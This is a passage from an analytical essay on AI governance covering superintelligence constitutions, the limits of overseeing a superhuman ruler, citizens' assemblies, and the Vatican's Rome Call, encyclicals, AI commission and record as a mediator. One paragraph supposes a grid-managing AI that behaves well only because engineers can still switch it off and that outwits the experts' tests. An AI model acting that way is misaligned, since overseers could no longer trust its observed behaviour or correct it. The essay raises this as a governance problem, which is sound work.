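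Others have proposed a constitution to guide a superintelligence itself. Its drafters would have to decide whether to put humans ahead of animals and other minds, including AIs, and how much of it to make permanent. A detailed text could preserve the moral errors of its time. Many respectable people three centuries ago would have written one that allowed slavery. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested instead that a superintelligence should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. This would avoid making today's opinions permanent, but nobody could check the answer, because people do not hold those views yet.

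A citizens' assembly could more realistically agree on a short list of things that no AI should ever do, and on a procedure for changing the list. Developers would still have to train their models to follow the list, and they do not yet know how to do so reliably.

### Overseeing what people cannot understand

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government all assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Rost imagines a superintelligence with limited powers to govern and tests the arrangement in six ways. It fails four of the tests. Better institutions might solve two of the problems, which are how to stop its powers from growing and how to keep the system stable under stress. Rost thinks the other two need new political theory:

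- *Public reasons.* Citizens should be able to follow the reasons for the decisions that govern them. They could not do so if the reasoning were beyond any human.
- *Freedom from domination.* People are not free under a ruler they cannot effectively challenge, even if that ruler always treats them well.

Courts, auditors and voters normally act as separate checks, but they would also tend to fail together, because all of them depend on people being able to tell what the ruler is doing.

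People accept decisions they don't understand, such as those of surgeons and central bankers, when the results are good. The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority allows for this, but only if people can judge the results for themselves. Suppose an assembly reviewed an AI that had run a country's electricity grid for five years. Its members could see that the power had stayed on and bills had fallen, but not whether the AI was behaving well only because engineers could still switch it off. The experts advising them could not tell either, if the AI understood the experts' tests better than they did.

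An assembly would therefore be most useful before anyone gave such a system power, while people could still refuse. It could decide which powers an AI should never have, such as command of the police, and who must always be able to take back the powers it is given. Members would not need to understand how the AI worked to make those decisions.

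## The Vatican as a moral authority on AI

The pope's standing comes from a religious office that about 1.4 billion Catholics recognise, whereas a citizens' assembly would get its standing from the lottery that chose its members. The pope has no inspectors, and no AI company depends on him for chips, customers or permission. The Vatican is therefore the most purely symbolic of the nine cases, although the pope, unlike other religious leaders, can also join treaties.

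### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institute that studies the ethics of medicine and technology, launched the *Rome Call for AI Ethics* on 28 February 2020. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry also signed it. The document runs to a few pages and ends with six principles. Pope Francis later set up the RenAIssance Foundation to promote it, and a page on the foundation's website, *The Call*, words several of the principles more strictly.

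| Principle | Text of 2020 | Foundation's website |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI must be explainable "in principle" | AI must be understandable to everyone |
| Inclusion | Developers must consider the needs of all human beings | AI must not discriminate against anyone |
| Responsibility | Those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly | Some person must always answer for what a machine does |
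| Impartiality | Do not create bias or act on it | The same |
| Reliability | AI must be able to work reliably | AI must be reliable |
| Security and privacy | AI must be secure and respect users' privacy | The same |

According to the website, signatories commit to "follow and comply with" the principles, but in the text they signed, they only "express their desire to work together" to promote them. No developer can yet fully explain why a large language model gives a particular answer, so a company that sells one cannot meet the website's stricter wording. Neither version provides for inspections, complaints or the removal of a signatory.

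The research director of AI and Faith, a group that studies religious approaches to AI, compared the Call with more than 30 other statements of AI ethics. The group's *AI and Ethics* rates the Call among the shorter and vaguer statements and criticises its lack of consequences for signatories that break it. The Call is more specific about regulation. It advocates new rules on high-risk technologies such as facial recognition, and some form of "duty of explanation" to people affected by an algorithm's decisions.

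The Call has spread furthest among religions. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed it at the Vatican in January 2023, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* (2024). In July 2024 the organisers took it to Hiroshima, which the academy's president called "a place of the highest symbolic value" (Holy See Press Office, 2024). Eleven religions took part, and the RenAIssance Foundation counted sixteen new signatories.

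Companies have joined more slowly. Cisco signed in April 2024, according to ABC News' *Cisco Systems joins Microsoft, IBM in Vatican pledge to ensure ethical use*, and Qualcomm followed in June 2025. Salesforce became the fifth large technology company to sign in October 2025, according to the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025). All five are American, and they do not include Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

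### What two popes have asked for

In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Francis also urged governments to adopt a binding treaty regulating how people develop and use AI. That June he told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He did not design an agency to enforce the treaty, although his predecessor, Benedict XVI, had called in 2009 for a "true world political authority" to deal with problems such as disarmament and financial crises.

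In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that would spread authority more widely. Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas* explains that the note applied subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest body able to handle a matter should decide it. Subsidiarity is compatible with a treaty, because no smaller body can handle the most dangerous systems alone.

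Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026, has more authority than the note because it is a pope's own formal teaching. Leo warns that technology "detached from ethics and responsibility" could make decisions about life and death faster and more impersonal, and make force look like a ready option. He wants new technologies to serve the common good, but a government or company could agree with all of this without letting anyone check what it did.

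The Vatican is following up the encyclical through its own commission, which Leo approved shortly before publishing the encyclical. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* lists the commission's seven members: four dicasteries, or departments of the Church's central government, and three academies. The dicasteries are responsible for human development, doctrine, culture and education, and communication. The human development dicastery coordinates the commission for its first year. The academies are the one that launched the Rome Call and those for the natural and the social sciences.

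The commission's main job is to help these bodies share information about their work on AI, including rules for its use inside the Holy See. It is also supposed to consult experts, help local churches and watch for the dangers that Leo describes. Its legal basis is an article of Church law for matters that need "mutual and frequent consultation" between departments, according to *Pope approves creation of interdicasterial commission on artificial intelligence* (de Carvalho, 2026). The National Catholic Register's *Vatican Sets Up Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that each member body delegates one representative and that the pope reassigns or renews the coordinating role every year.

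Pope Leo's AI commission is a coordinating committee. Gioino (2026), in *Pope Leo launches an AI commission*, rightly calls it "less a regulator" than a way to give the Church a more organised voice. The Secretariat of State, which conducts the Vatican's diplomacy, is only an observer, so the commission does not appear to be preparing to negotiate a treaty. The pope can impose binding rules on AI within the Vatican. Since January 2025, Vatican guidelines have required people to disclose AI-generated content and banned uses that conflict with the Church's mission.

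### A church that can join treaties

The Holy See, meaning the pope and the Church's central government, has its own standing in international law, separate from that of the 44-hectare Vatican City. It has diplomatic relations with more than 180 countries. It has been a permanent observer at the UN since 1964, so its diplomats can speak in the General Assembly but cannot vote. Although it has no nuclear reactors, it has been a full member of the International Atomic Energy Agency since the agency began in 1957.

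The Holy See could join an inspection agency for AI or ratify the kind of treaty that Pope Francis wanted. It has already helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The convention was the first binding international treaty on AI, but it leaves out national defence and gives each country a lot of freedom in how it deals with private companies.

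The Holy See has no AI industry to restrain, so its signature on an AI agreement has little direct effect. Signing can encourage others to sign, but the countries that matter most may still refuse. The Holy See ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons on the day it opened for signature in 2017, and no nuclear-armed country has joined.

The Vatican's position is more useful for mediation. In the 1929 treaty with Italy that created Vatican City, the Holy See agreed to stay out of disputes between states unless both sides asked for its help. Argentina and Chile asked for that help in 1979.

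### The Beagle Channel

In 1977 a court of arbitration awarded Chile three small islands near the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. Argentina rejected the decision, and in December 1978 its military government sent forces to seize islands in the area, but storms delayed them. Pope John Paul II offered to send an envoy, and both governments accepted.

The envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samorè, travelled between the two capitals. On 8 January 1979 the foreign ministers met in Montevideo and formally asked the pope to mediate. They also promised to return their troops to their early 1977 positions and not to use force.

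The settlement took much longer. In December 1980 John Paul proposed that Chile keep the islands and that the two countries share resources in much of the sea beyond them. Chile accepted, but Argentina did not. The deadlock lasted until Argentina had lost the Falklands War and its generals had given up power. About four-fifths of Argentine voters then backed a compromise in a referendum. In November 1984 the two countries signed a treaty at the Vatican that gave Chile the islands and Argentina most of the disputed waters.

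Several conditions made this possible. Both populations were overwhelmingly Catholic, so a general could make a concession to the pope that would have looked like surrender if made to the other side. The dispute had only two parties, who could divide what they were arguing about, and each could see whether the other's ships and troops had withdrawn. The Montevideo agreement also stopped the situation from getting worse, which gave the mediators six years. Even so, the pope could not make Argentina accept his proposal, and could only keep the peace until Argentine politics changed.

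### Could the pope mediate over AI?

Few of those conditions hold between the United States and China. The Chinese government is officially atheist and has no diplomatic relations with the Holy See, which recognises Taiwan. The two reached an agreement in 2018 on appointing Catholic bishops in China, so they can negotiate. But a Chinese leader would gain little at home by deferring to a pope.

Pope Leo is in an escalating public dispute with President Trump. Gioino reports that the dispute has complicated relations with Washington since the start of the US war in Iran, and that Trump's account posted and then deleted an AI-generated image of Trump in a Christ-like pose. Leo is the first American pope, and roughly a fifth of American adults are Catholic, so he can reach voters and members of Congress without going through the White House. This reach might help to pass a law, but mediation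 needs the president's consent.

AI is also harder to divide than a few islands. Each government would want to verify that the other had slowed down, and the devices needed to do this do not exist yet. A standstill like the one agreed in Montevideo would require companies to stop training new models. Without it, six years of talks would be useless because the systems under discussion would be obsolete long before the talks ended.

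The Vatican has sometimes helped governments with less in common. In 2014 Francis wrote to Barack Obama and to Raúl Castro, Cuba's communist president, and the Vatican hosted their negotiators shortly before the two countries announced that they would restore relations. Both already wanted a deal and needed somewhere discreet to complete it. The most realistic equivalent for AI would be a narrow agreement, such as Mark Robinson's proposed first step, a promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both said that people should keep control of those decisions. The Vatican could host talks to make that a formal commitment, but Geneva or Singapore could too, and China would probably prefer either.

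### Has the Rome Call changed any company's conduct?

There appears to be no public evidence that signing the Rome Call changed what any company built, sold or refused to sell. The foundation's report on its work from October 2022 to October 2023 lists conferences, signatures and a research paper on migration, but no checks on signatories. IBM described its arrangements for AI ethics on the Call's first anniversary, in a statement published by the FAO (2021), and reaffirmed its commitment at Hiroshima. A company's account of its own good practices cannot show that the Call caused them.

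The most promising case for the Call's influence came within four months of its launch, when two signatories announced limits on selling facial recognition, which the Call had singled out as needing regulation. But the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd explain the timing much better. During those protests, in June 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and three days later Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress had passed a law on it. Between those two announcements, Amazon, which had not signed the Call, suspended police use of its own system for a year.

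*In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020) noted that neither Microsoft nor IBM had said whether it would police what customers did with AI on its cloud services. Microsoft did so in one prominent case in September 2025, when it cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was using the company's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had signed the Rome Call, justified the decision by citing the company's terms of service and its policy on privacy. The decision followed reporting by journalists and protests by employees, and the Vatican had no part in the process.

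This record supports the charge of "ethics-washing", in which companies make vague promises in place of real changes. Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020) quoted that criticism of company guidelines on the day the Call was launched. The Next Web describes the related accusation that such programmes help companies deflect criticism and ward off regulation. The Call seems poorly suited to warding off regulation, since its text advocates more of it. But signatories get a ceremony at the Vatican, often with the pope, and give up nothing measurable in return.

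A similar concern applies to the encyclical. Gioino reported beforehand that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, would join Pope Leo for its release. The Vatican needs to talk to developers if it wants to understand or influence them, but appearing beside the pope also gives Anthropic valuable publicity, and he might later need to criticise the company.

The foundation could reduce the problem at little expense by asking each signatory to publicly name one product or contract a year that it had changed or refused because of the principles. It could then remove signatories that did not answer. Removal would not directly cost a company money, but newspapers would report it. The foundation might hesitate because it measures its progress partly by how many organisations sign.

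### One faith and few engineers

Some people will object to a single church speaking for humanity on AI. The academy's views have shaped controversial Catholic positions on stem-cell research, gene editing and cloning, so many non-Catholics have reasons to distrust it. The Rome Call avoids much of this problem by citing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead of scripture. AI and Faith criticises the text for never mentioning God, but this probably made it easier for eleven religions to support. An encyclical is openly Catholic, so it will be harder for others to adopt.

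The Pontifical Academy of Sciences partly offsets the Vatican's lack of technical staff. It chooses members for their research, regardless of religion, and has included many Nobel laureates. Its members can tell a pope whether a claim about AI is plausible, but they cannot test an unreleased model, so the Vatican has to rely on developers and outside evaluators for facts about particular systems.

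Supporters can reply that the Vatican brings together people who would not otherwise meet. It has persuaded rabbis, imams and competing technology companies to endorse the same text, and for years it held private meetings with executives from Google, Microsoft and Cisco. This is an achievement, though the companies include no Chinese developers.

### From a moral norm to a law

Supporters also argue that a moral authority can state norms that others later write into law. The Rome Call is weak evidence for this. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, much like the Call's "duty of explanation", but an EU expert group had published fuller guidelines in 2019, before the Call.

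An older encyclical is better evidence of the Church's influence on law. Leo XIV chose his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose *Rerum Novarum* argued in 1891 that employers owed workers enough to live on. John A. Ryan, an American priest, developed the idea in *A Living Wage* and helped to draft Minnesota's 1913 minimum-wage law, which turned this general duty into one the state could enforce. The United States adopted a national minimum wage in 1938. Unions and secular reformers also wanted these laws, so the Church deserves only part of the credit.

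It took 22 years to get from *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical on labor, to Minnesota's minimum wage law. At that pace, *Magnifica Humanitas* would produce its first statute in 2048. Catholic lawyers and bishops could move faster by starting with the principles that are easiest to legislate. For example, the principle that some person must always answer for what a machine does could become a rule that every AI agent has a named owner who pays for the damage it causes. "AI must be reliable" would be a harder place to start because it is almost too vague for a court to apply.
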